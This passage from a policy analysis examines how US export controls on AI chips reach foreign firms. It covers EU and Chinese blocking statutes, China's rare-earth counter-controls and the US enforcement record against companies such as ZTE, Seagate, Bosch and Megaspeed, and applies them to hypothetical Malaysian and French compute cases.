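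EU law would complicate a French permit system. Under the AI Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorizes it. But the Act leaves national security to the member states, and a model that could help someone cause an epidemic is plausibly a national security matter. France would probably have to defend the permit system on that basis, and the developer could challenge it in the French courts. That challenge would still be a much more ordinary dispute than one over American jurisdiction in France.

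France could also control the finished weights. In February 2024 it began requiring licenses to export quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced chips, under the same provision of EU export law the Dutch used. If it added the weights of dangerous models to these controls, they would cover the sale to a Brazilian company that BIS can no longer regulate.

Persuading France to do any of this would be harder. French officials would be restricting a French company, perhaps one they had supported as an alternative to American developers, and they would want to see the evidence. Singapore's experience with Supermicro suggests that they might not see all of it, especially if it came from American intelligence. They would also ask whether the United States restricted its own developers in the same way, and they might doubt it, having just seen Washington exempt American companies from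 the new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia.

The bargain over chipmaking machines suggests terms that France could accept. BIS could require a license for chips used in dangerous training runs and exempt countries that regulate such runs, as it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. France would regulate the runs under its own law, and French companies would not have to apply to Washington. The American rule would then matter mainly if a developer tried to move a run to a country without such a law. The terms would also have to bind American developers, since France has no company like ASML to bargain with and would have little reason to accept a stricter rule than its main competitor did.

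Without French consent, BIS could still threaten the developer's supply of chips, which might work if the company planned to train another large model soon. The threat might also lead France to side with the developer, as it did with Dresser's French subsidiary in 1982, and France could do more than protest.

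## Blocking statutes and counter-controls

A blocking statute forbids or discourages compliance with another state's extraterritorial measures. Britain used one, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, against the American pipeline embargo in 1982. The Act lets a minister name a foreign measure that threatens British trading interests and direct people doing business in Britain not to obey it. Parliament passed it mainly in response to American antitrust lawsuits against British companies. On June 30, 1982, the trade secretary named the American reexport rules, and in August he directed four companies to carry out their pipeline contracts. Disobeying him was an offense. This is still the clearest example of a government using a blocking statute against the EAR.

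Later statutes mostly follow one pattern. The government lists the foreign laws it rejects and bans compliance with them. Its courts refuse to recognize foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies that lose money because of the laws can sue to recover it. A company that would suffer badly by defying the foreign rule can ask for permission to obey it.

### The EU's blocking regulation

The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96 in November 1996, after Congress passed laws penalizing foreigners for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Article 11 applies the regulation to companies incorporated in the EU and to people living or working there. A California company's French subsidiary has to follow it, but the parent does not.

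Article 5 of the EU Blocking Statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, "actively or by deliberate omission". Under Article 2, a company must tell the Commission within 30 days when a listed law affects its interests. Article 4 stops European courts from recognizing foreign judgments and official decisions that give effect to a listed law, so the United States could not collect a fine in France if the fine was based on such a law. Article 6 lets a company recover its losses from whoever caused them, if necessary through the sale of that party's assets in the EU. Each member state sets its own penalties, which in Germany go up to €500,000.

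Article 5 also lets the Commission authorize a company to comply with the foreign law if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. Under the Commission's guidance, even applying for an American license to do business that law forbids counts as compliance, so a company needs the Commission's permission before it applies.

The annex lists American laws and regulations on Cuba and Iran, but not ECRA or the EAR's controls on chips. A French cloud company therefore does not break the regulation if it refuses to rent H100s to a Chinese developer because of the remote access rule.

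The Commission could change this fairly quickly. It can amend the annex itself, and the European Parliament and the member states then have two months to object. In 2018 the Commission took three months to add the Iran sanctions that President Trump was bringing back. It could not sensibly list the whole EAR, because that would forbid European companies to follow American rules on missile parts. But it could list a single provision such as section 744.24, as the annex already does with two sections of a law on Cuba. The Commission would still face governments that run their own chip-related controls alongside the American ones, above all the Dutch.

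Listing the chip rules would do little for the developer in the French case. If BIS cut off its supply, the regulation would forbid a French distributor from refusing an order for that reason, but the distributor would have no chips to deliver. The regulation does not bind Nvidia in California or TSMC in Taiwan. The developer could sue for damages under Article 6 and try to collect from Nvidia's European assets, but this would take years and would not get it the chips.

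An older French law, Law 68-678 of 1968, might matter more. It forbids anyone to request or hand over economic, industrial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty provides for it. If BIS asked the French developer for its training logs to build a case, the developer could commit an offense by sending them directly. BIS would have to ask the French authorities for them.

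### Bank Melli and the burden of proof

Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet lines to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran for about €2,000 a month. In November 2018, days after American sanctions on the bank resumed, Telekom ended the contracts at once and gave no reason. It sent similar notices to at least four other companies with Iranian links. Telekom's parent, Deutsche Telekom, made about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and the Hamburg appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply Article 5 of the EU blocking statute.

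In December 2021, the EU Court of Justice held in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* that the EU blocking statute's ban on complying with listed American laws applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company therefore breaks the ban if it complies out of caution. It can still end a contract without giving reasons if national law allows that. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason.

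A national court can then annul the termination, but it has to check that this would not hurt the company out of proportion to the regulation's aims. It should weigh how likely the company is to lose money, how much it could lose, and whether it asked the Commission for permission to comply, which Telekom had not done.

If section 744.24 were on the list, a French cloud company that dropped its Chinese customers the week after BIS published the rule would struggle to prove it had an innocent reason. But it would have a strong proportionality argument, because losing access to Nvidia could end its business. Companies that depend heavily on the foreign state are therefore the most likely to escape the European ban.

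The EU's blocking regulation has not worked well against strong American pressure. The French oil company Total left a large gas project in Iran in 2018 after failing to get a waiver from American sanctions, saying that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. The regulation has sometimes helped in smaller disputes. In 2007 Austria began proceedings against the bank BAWAG, which had closed its Cuban customers' accounts because an American investor was buying it. Austria dropped the case after the bank got American permission to keep the customers and reopened their accounts.

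### China's blocking laws

China has built several overlapping instruments since 2020, and they are less predictable than the EU's because none has a fixed annex.

| Instrument | What it does | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Restricts trade, investment and entry for foreign companies that cut off or discriminate against Chinese ones | Repeatedly, against foreign companies |
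| Blocking Rules (January 2021) | Let the Commerce Ministry forbid compliance in China with a particular foreign measure | First order on May 2, 2026 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | Bans carrying out discriminatory foreign measures and lets injured Chinese companies sue | Countermeasures and several lawsuits |
| Order 835 (April 2026) | Lets the government forbid help with foreign measures it finds improper, and blacklist those who promote them | First finding on May 15, 2026 |

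The 2021 Blocking Rules cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in a third country. The remote access rule fits that description, since it keeps a Chinese developer from renting chips from a Malaysian company. Chinese companies can apply to the ministry for an exemption, as EU companies can to the Commission.

The ministry waited five years to issue an order under these rules. On May 2, 2026, it forbade compliance with American sanctions on five refineries that the United States accused of buying Iranian oil. According to Caixin Global (2026), the order came eight days after Washington sanctioned a subsidiary of the refiner Hengli Petrochemical. The law firm Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds Chinese people and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries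 of foreign companies, and foreigners in China. A foreign bank's Shanghai subsidiary would therefore break Chinese law by freezing a refinery's account and risk American sanctions by keeping it open. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs suggests that such a company apply to the Chinese ministry for an exemption or to the U.S. Treasury for a license.

Order 835 is wider in scope, and Zheng, Ying and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun describe it as intended for conflicts with foreign export controls as well as sanctions and court orders. Penalties include fines, limits on sending data into or out of China, and bans on entering or leaving the country. The law firm Reed Smith notes that serious violations can also be prosecuted under existing criminal law. The Chinese government first used the order against the European Commission's demands for records in a subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese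 maker of security scanners.

Lawyers disagree about how far that first finding reaches. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes it as binding people and companies within China. Debevoise notes that its text forbids any "organization or individual" from helping, and that Order 835 arguably applies abroad, although it is unclear what a foreigner outside China, such as a Malaysian operator, would have to do.

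### Have these laws been used over chips?

China does not appear to have issued a prohibition order over chip controls as of early December 2026, but it has taken several related steps. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips, the Commerce Ministry said that anyone who carried out or assisted the American measure might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That October, it added TechInsights, a Canadian chip-teardown company that had analyzed Huawei's chips, to the Unreliable Entity List.

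Wingtech, a Chinese semiconductor company on the U.S. Entity List, is suing its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia in a Chinese court for about $1.2 billion. According to Morrison Foerster, Wingtech wants compensation for restrictions that the Dutch government and a Dutch court placed on its control of Nexperia in 2025. A ruling for Wingtech could encourage other Chinese companies to sue over export controls, though the measures it complains about are Dutch.

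China probably has a practical reason for its restraint. The refineries buy their oil outside the American system, so they can keep working if Chinese companies ignore the sanctions. Fortune (2026) reports that private refiners depend less on American finance than the big state ones do, and that payments in yuan are harder for American officials to see. An order over chips would bind Nvidia's employees in Shanghai, but they do not ship GPUs from Taiwan, so China would gain no chips, and Nvidia might respond by closing the Shanghai office.

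### Rare earths and the American model

A state can also answer an export control with one of its own. Such counter-controls burden foreigners, whereas a blocking statute burdens companies at home. In December 2024, the day after BIS tightened its chip rules, China banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

The rare earth rules that China announced on October 9, 2025 went much further, requiring Chinese licenses for certain goods that foreigners made abroad and sold to other foreigners. China's ministries modeled the rules quite closely on those of BIS. Rare earths are metals, such as dysprosium and terbium, that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and China processes most of the world's supply.

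| Question | U.S. rule | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| How much home-country content brings a foreign product under control? | Usually more than 25 percent of its value | 0.1 percent, for listed rare-earth goods |
| What if foreigners made it with home-country technology? | The foreign direct product rule can apply | Covered, for rare-earth mining, processing and magnet technology |
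| What about companies that a listed company owns? | Covered from 50 percent ownership, under the Affiliates Rule | Covered from 50 percent ownership |
| What about citizens working abroad? | U.S. persons may not help with certain weapons and military work | Chinese citizens need permission to help foreign rare-earth producers |

Under these rules, a Japanese company that made magnets with a little Chinese dysprosium would have needed Beijing's permission to sell them to a Dutch machine maker. China would have reviewed case by case any application connected with making chips at 14 nanometers or below, which include every leading AI chip, or with developing AI that has potential military uses. It could thus have interfered with AI training abroad by restricting materials for chip factories, without any rule about data centers.

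The resemblance is awkward for the Chinese government, which condemns American "long-arm jurisdiction". CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Order 835, notes that the order expressly affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time. China's position now seems to be that some extraterritorial rules are justified, including its own.

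### The bargain and its extension

China's October rules came ten days after BIS announced its Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company owned by a listed company could fall outside the Entity List's restrictions. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, individually or together, and applied the same test down the ownership chain. Teter estimates that it added tens of thousands of companies. A Malaysian company would have been covered if a listed Chinese firm held 50 percent of its shares, even if BIS did not know the company existed.

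Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, an end-user control it had defended on security grounds, for a year after about six weeks in force. China suspended its October controls for the same period. Those controls had helped China secure the suspension of the American rule, even though most of them had not yet taken effect.

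Both suspensions are still in place. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the American one through January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the matching Chinese extension, announced on November 9. China's April 2025 licensing rules for some rare earths were not part of the suspension, so they can still slow down foreign manufacturers.

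### November 17 and after

BIS released the remote access rule a week after those extensions and three days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Two Chinese ministries responded on November 17. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It asked for talks and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

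The United States went ahead with the rule, which took effect on November 19. Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen that day, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China, by contrast, announced on November 24 that it would extend its pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until January 27 (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*).

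On December 1 the Commerce Ministry complained about the rule again, in a reply to an American advisory warning businesses about China's new laws. The reply, published in full in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国发布中国商业风险提示答记者问* (2026), lists the rule with other American measures, including telecom restrictions and sanctions on Chinese AI startups. The ministry described China's own laws as defensive and announced no measure against the rule.

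China can act faster than this when it wants to. On August 5 it retaliated against a series of American restrictions, the latest only five days old, with several measures at once. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that they included tighter controls on drone parts and a ban on dealing with six American organizations that had helped enforce sanctions over Xinjiang. One of the six, Altana Technologies, sells software for screening supply chains. China could impose a similar ban on a company that screens data-center tenants for Chinese ownership. It still objects to the remote access rule, but has probably not retaliated against it because it values the truce more for now.

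### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

The operator in the Malaysian case rents about 3,250 H100s to a Chinese developer under a contract with two years left to run. The operator is subject to more than one legal system.

| Legal system | What it requires | What it can do to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A license, or a cut to below 12,000,000 TPP, by February 17, 2027 | Stop new chips, repairs and software; put it on the Entity List; impose penalties |
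| China | Nothing yet, though a prohibition order could forbid it to end the service | Ban Chinese companies from dealing with it; bar its executives; seize its assets in China; award the tenant damages |
| Malaysia | Compliance with the American rule, on a minister's instructions | Little under existing law, though the government approves data-center projects |
| The law governing the contract | Two more years of service, unless the contract allows an exit | Award the tenant damages |

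The US side of the conflict is straightforward because the operator knows who its tenant is and BIS does not accept compliance with Chinese law as an excuse.

The operator's exposure in China depends largely on whether it has a presence there. If it has a sales office in Shenzhen, the ministry can fine the office and a court can freeze its bank account. Morrison Foerster reports, for example, that Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million that the banks froze under American sanctions. If the operator has nothing in China, its tenant could still win a judgment there, but a Malaysian court would generally enforce it only if the operator had been present in China or had accepted the Chinese court's authority.

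The tenant could do better by suing under the contract, in Malaysia or before an arbitrator in Singapore. Malaysian law excuses a party when performance becomes unlawful, but the American rule does not make renting out a server unlawful in Malaysia. Nor does the trade minister's advice to comply, which is not a statute. The operator therefore needs a clause that lets it suspend service when export rules require it. With one, it would probably win in Malaysia, but a Chinese court might refuse to apply the clause on public policy grounds.

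### Following the supply

The operator's choice is easier than the legal complications suggest. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour for each H100, the tenant owes it about $114 million over the remaining two years. If the operator ends the contract and rents the same chips to others at $1.60, it loses about $23 million and the tenant may claim damages, but the operator survives. If it keeps the tenant and loses access to Nvidia, it earns the $114 million but is left with old chips it cannot replace and perhaps no bank willing to lend to it.

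Total and Telekom were in a similar position, and both gave in to the state that could do them lasting harm. The Chinese refiners defied the same state because it controlled less of what they needed. In each case, the company's dependence on a supplier, lender or market explains its behavior better than the strength of its legal argument.

An operator might choose differently if it already has all the chips it wants, or if it built its data center for a single Chinese customer that pays for everything. About half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market, so some operators there may be close to this position. For them, losing Chinese customers could be worse than losing access to Nvidia chips, especially if Huawei begins to export its Ascend chips in large numbers. Relying on a Chinese supplier would also make China's blocking laws more effective, because an operator that broke them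 could lose its supply of chips.

Chinese companies also make many of the optical transceivers that carry data between GPUs in data centers. A ban on supplying them to operators that evict Chinese tenants would quickly affect Malaysia. It would also hurt the Chinese manufacturers and the Malaysian government, whose goodwill China wants.

The October 2025 rules suggest that China can threaten American and allied manufacturers with a magnet shortage and ask Washington to relax the rule in return, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. It would then not have to win over Malaysian operators one at a time. The timing suits such a bargain because the suspensions on both sides end on January 10, 2027, about five weeks before existing data centers must get a license or reduce their service to Chinese customers.

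## The enforcement record against foreign firms

A Malaysian operator deciding whether to keep a Chinese tenant has to guess what the United States would do to it. The best evidence is how American officials have treated other companies and how long they took to act.

### What each penalty depends on

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the illegal transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars per violation, whichever is greater. The Justice Department can prosecute people who break the rules willfully, and a court can imprison them for up to 20 years. The government can normally collect a fine only if the company has assets or business in the United States, because foreign courts rarely enforce another state's penalties.

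A denial order, by contrast, forbids a company to take part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and forbids everyone else to supply it with such items or service the ones it has. BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing and renew it every 180 days. An Entity List addition is milder in principle, since suppliers can still apply for a license, though BIS often says in advance that it will refuse. Both measures work even if the target owns nothing in the United States, because its suppliers carry them out. The harm to the target depends on how much it needs American technology.

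A government can imprison only people in its custody, so jailing someone who is abroad usually requires another government's help. Extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and some states, including France and China, do not extradite their own citizens. Executives are easier to arrest when they travel. In 2013 FBI agents arrested a manager of the French engineering company Alstom as he landed in New York. He spent about two years in American prisons in a case about bribes in Indonesia.

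### ZTE: a fine, then a denial order

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, sent about $32 million of American goods to Iran between 2010 and 2016 and made 283 shipments of controlled items to North Korea. It also lied to investigators. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty in Texas, where it had a subsidiary, and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion. The government suspended $300 million of that and a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement.

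ZTE paid, and still made a profit of about 4.6 billion yuan that year. But it had told BIS that it had disciplined 35 employees involved in the scheme, when it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the denial order. ZTE could no longer buy Qualcomm's processors or many of the American components in its network equipment, and 24 days later it announced that its main operations had stopped.

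President Trump then intervened on ZTE's behalf. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept for ten years compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department. BIS lifted the order in July. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018.

The legal theory was simple because the goods were American and so fell under the EAR without the foreign direct product rule. ZTE was also unusually dependent on American suppliers. The case shows that a denial order can stop a large foreign company within weeks, and that the company's government can get the order lifted by making it part of a wider negotiation.

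### Huawei: an arrest in Canada and a long wait for trial

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Vancouver airport on December 1, 2018, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her and the company of misleading banks about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada had no comparable sanctions on Iran, but lying to a bank is fraud there too, so a Canadian judge let the extradition case continue.

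China detained two Canadians within days of Meng's arrest. She fought extradition for almost three years, until American prosecutors agreed in September 2021 to defer her prosecution in return for her agreement to a statement of facts. She flew home, China released the Canadians, and the prosecutors later dropped the charges. Canada had suffered heavily for cooperating, and another government might remember that when the United States asks it to arrest a well-connected Chinese executive.

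The case against Huawei itself has moved even more slowly. Prosecutors announced the indictment in January 2019 and added racketeering and trade-secret charges a year later. Huawei pleaded not guilty. In July 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn refused to dismiss most of the charges. The trial was scheduled at the time for May 2026, more than seven years after the indictment was announced.

Export controls hurt Huawei much sooner. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019 and cut it off from TSMC's factories in September 2020. Its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to about 862 billion yuan, close to its peak, and it was selling phones with processors made in China. Few companies have Huawei's engineers, home market and government support, so its recovery is weak evidence of how a Malaysian cloud operator would do.

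### Seagate, Bosch and the sale of ordinary goods

When the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule took effect in 2020, Seagate announced that it would keep selling hard drives to Huawei, while the other two makers stopped. Seagate became Huawei's only supplier and signed a three-year cooperation agreement, according to WTTL. JD Supra reports that Seagate ordered or caused 429 shipments totaling 7.4 million drives over about a year.

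Seagate made the drives in stages at plants in several countries, from the magnetic discs and read-write heads to final assembly and testing. It considered only the last stage when it decided that the rule did not apply. BIS considered the whole chain, and the use of American-derived machines at an earlier stage made even a drive assembled in Asia from foreign parts subject to the EAR.

In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. BIS called this its largest standalone administrative penalty. Seagate also accepted several years of audits and a five-year suspended denial order. Constantine Cannon (2023) puts the sales at more than $1 billion, so the legal maximum, twice their value, was over $2 billion. Seagate could pay $15 million a quarter over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*,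 but by BIS's account the total was still about twice its profit from the sales.

Seagate's managers ran the company from California, so its case is weak evidence about truly foreign firms. Bosch, the German engineering group, is a better test. BIS's *News and Updates* describes a June 2026 settlement over about $72.4 million of car software and motion sensors for phones, watches and cars, which Bosch had sold to Huawei and its affiliates between September 2020 and September 2024. Bosch had made the goods abroad, and BIS claimed jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule, as it had with Seagate.

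Bosch reported the violations itself and paid $36.2 million, exactly half the value of the sales. It also has a large American business to protect. A company like that has strong reasons to settle. No court tested BIS's theory in either case.

American companies have paid more in proportion to the sales involved. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million for sending $126 million of equipment through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS described the penalty as the maximum the statute allows. In July 2025 Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million, on top of $45 million in forfeitures to the Justice Department. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had used an alias for the customer while supplying a military university that builds supercomputers.

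Most of these cases depended on who the buyer was. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that six of BIS's seven enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 came from Entity List violations. A prosecutor can use invoices to prove that a company shipped goods to Huawei. It is much harder to prove that the company knew what a buyer would do with a chip, which a rule on dangerous training would require.

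### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found silicon made by TSMC, which had stopped working for Huawei four years earlier. The design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. A researcher at RAND, an American think tank, later estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips of that design.

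The chips needed a license if Huawei was a party to the sale, so the dispute would be about whether TSMC knew or should have known that it was. TSMC can argue that a customer deceived it. BIS can answer that TSMC should have asked more questions when a little-known company ordered so many chips with a design resembling Huawei's own AI processor.

BIS acted within weeks to restrict future shipments. In November 2024 it sent TSMC a letter requiring a license for advanced AI chips going to Chinese customers, and TSMC suspended those sales. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and introduced the presumption, described earlier, that certain advanced chips need a license. Its action on past shipments has been much slower. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but BIS does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026.

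BIS could hardly issue a denial order against TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, because cutting it off from American equipment would damage the American AI industry more than any smuggler has. The United States therefore has great power over TSMC's individual sales but much less power to threaten the company's existence. A threat to cut off a medium-sized Malaysian data center is more believable because no American company would suffer much.

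### People who ship AI servers

Since 2025 American prosecutors have concentrated on people accused of smuggling AI chips. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count 17 defendants in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a common pattern of relabeled goods, stops in Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate.

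The largest case concerns about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the company, a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor. The contractor has since pleaded guilty (Holloway 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*). The co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

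The other cases are smaller. Prosecutors in Texas obtained a guilty plea in 2025 from a businessman and his company over Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, and charged two other men. Prosecutors also charged four people in Florida that year, and two in a Californian case. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

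These five cases have 13 defendants, at least ten of whom lived in the United States when prosecutors charged them. An eleventh, a Canadian, ran a company in Virginia. The Taiwanese sales manager was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Several defendants were Chinese citizens, but almost all of them were living or doing business where American agents could arrest them. The foreign buyers often appear in the court papers only as unnamed companies.

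Singapore's fraud prosecutions fill part of this gap, because its own courts can try the five people charged there without any extradition.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice also report an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties compared with the Biden administration. They don't explain the measure, but it can't be total fines. Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million under President Biden, so an eighteen-fold rise would mean at least $5.4 billion, while the fines for Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch add up to about $383 million.

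### Megaspeed: a listing without a proven violation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out computing power, resembles the operator in the Malaysian case more closely than any other company in the record. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

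The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, for records of its sales to the company. By the end of June, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, about 17 months before BIS imposed any formal restriction. The request may have been enough to persuade Nvidia, which had its reputation in Washington to consider.

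On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened. It will presumptively deny licenses to send the seven companies items subject to the EAR. The committee that made the decision, drawn from Commerce, Defense, State and other departments, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

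This is a much lower standard than a court would apply. Singapore's police could not prove an offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive over export declarations, but BIS did not have to prove anything to a judge. The Entity List is therefore quick and useful against companies that hide their customers, but a listing can also badly damage an innocent company. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba, which has a subsidiary among the other six companies, denies any diversion and promises to use all legal avenues. The FedEx and Changji Esquel decisions show that those avenues are narrow.

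No public report describes criminal charges against Megaspeed, although the Justice Department has been leading a criminal investigation since the inspection of June 2025.

### Who paid, and how long it took

| Target | Ties to the United States | Conduct | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (China) | Texas subsidiary; American components | Sales to Iran and North Korea | $1.19 billion (2017); denial order, then $1 billion more (2018) | 7 years from first shipments to first penalty |
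| Huawei (China) | American subsidiaries and suppliers | Alleged bank fraud and sanctions violations | Entity List (2019); prosecution | Over 7 years from indictment to scheduled trial |
| Seagate (run from California) | Headquarters and staff | 7.4 million hard drives to Huawei | $300 million (2023) | Under 3 years from first shipments |
| Cadence (California) | Headquarters and staff | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $95 million, plus $45 million in forfeitures (2025) | Almost 10 years |
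| Applied Materials (California) | Headquarters and staff | Chipmaking machines sent through Korea | $252 million (2026) | About 5 years |
| Bosch (Germany) | Large American business | Sensors and software to Huawei | $36 million (2026) | Almost 6 years |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | American machines and customers; Arizona factories | Chips for Sophgo that reached Huawei | New license requirements; no announced penalty | Over 2 years since discovery |
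| Megaspeed (Singapore) | Nvidia chips | Suspected diversion | Entity List (2026) | About 2 years from start of investigation |
| 13 people in five AI-chip cases | At least ten lived there | Alleged smuggling to China | Some guilty pleas; other cases pending | 1 to 3 years from first shipments to charges |

Five companies in the table paid fines, and managers in California ran three of them. The other two, ZTE and Bosch, were foreign but had a lot of business to lose in the United States. The table contains no fine on a company whose only tie to the country was its use of American chips. Megaspeed comes closest to that description, and BIS has so far used only the Entity List against it.

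These cases all concern goods that someone sold or shipped to a forbidden buyer or country, and none involved a penalty for training a model. BIS does not appear to have penalized anyone under its May 2025 guidance on training, and section 744.24 is too new to have produced a case.

The nearest precedent is from January 2025, when BIS added the Chinese developer Zhipu and its affiliates to the Entity List, saying that their AI research was advancing China's military modernization. BIS has therefore already used the list against a model developer for its AI research. Zhipu kept training models, including an image generator that it says it trained on Huawei hardware.

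Listings and letters take much less time than fines. BIS listed Sophgo about three months after TechInsights' discovery, and wrote to TSMC sooner. But BIS stops adding names to the list when diplomacy requires it. Koren and Spicher calculate that it added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none from October 2025 to late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. That gap coincided with the truce with China. A company deciding whether to obey BIS therefore also has to predict relations between Washington and Beijing.

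### Why suppliers fear a cutoff more than a fine

Suppose the 3,250 H100s in the Malaysian case are worth $25,000 each (an invented price), or about $81 million in total. If BIS fined the operator half their value, as it did with Bosch, the fine would be about $41 million. An operator that saw a 50% chance of being caught would expect to lose about $20 million. By the earlier estimate, it would lose about $23 million by ending the Chinese contract and renting the chips to someone else, so the fine would give it no financial reason to obey.

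BIS would probably seek a larger fine from an operator that hid the arrangement, since Bosch got credit for coming forward. The legal maximum, twice the value of the chips, would be about $163 million. Even so, the operator could treat the fine as a business expense, borrow the money and pay over several years, as Seagate could.

An operator can't budget for a denial order or a listing in that way, because it would lose access to the next generation of chips, replacement parts for its current ones and, very likely, its bank loans. Its customers would begin to leave as soon as they heard. Many suppliers also stop dealing with a suspect customer well before BIS asks them to, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

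### What the record predicts for the two cases

The record suggests that the United States has a strong hold on the operator in the Malaysian case. The operator buys American chips, borrows from banks that watch American lists, and matters little to the American economy. Malaysia's order to its data centers about Megaspeed and the other six companies also gives a listing some force in Malaysia. Most operators in that position would probably end the contract by the February deadline.

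BIS has much less power over the Chinese developer. It could add the company to the Entity List, but the company already can't lawfully receive advanced chips without a license. American courts can't reach its engineers if they stay in China, and no other government is likely to arrest them for renting a server. Malaysia has an extradition treaty with the United States, but renting computing power to a Chinese company does not seem to be a crime in Malaysia. If the developer has finished training and downloaded the weights by the time BIS finds out, enforcement will hurt only the operator.

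The French developer would be exposed in some of the ways Bosch was. It probably has American customers and bank accounts, and its executives travel. If BIS wrote a rule on dangerous training and the company broke it, the US could collect a fine and might arrest a manager visiting New York, though not one in Paris. But every fine in the table came years after the conduct, and the developer needs about three months to train its model.

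A listing could come faster, but it would not disable chips that the developer already has. BIS's orders against Russian airlines show how long installed equipment can stay in use. In April 2022 BIS issued a temporary denial order against Aeroflot, whose Boeing and Airbus jets need Western parts. Aeroflot and its subsidiaries still carried about 55 million passengers in 2024, compared with about 61 million in 2019. They found other sources for parts and repairs, though this was costly and perhaps put passengers at some risk.

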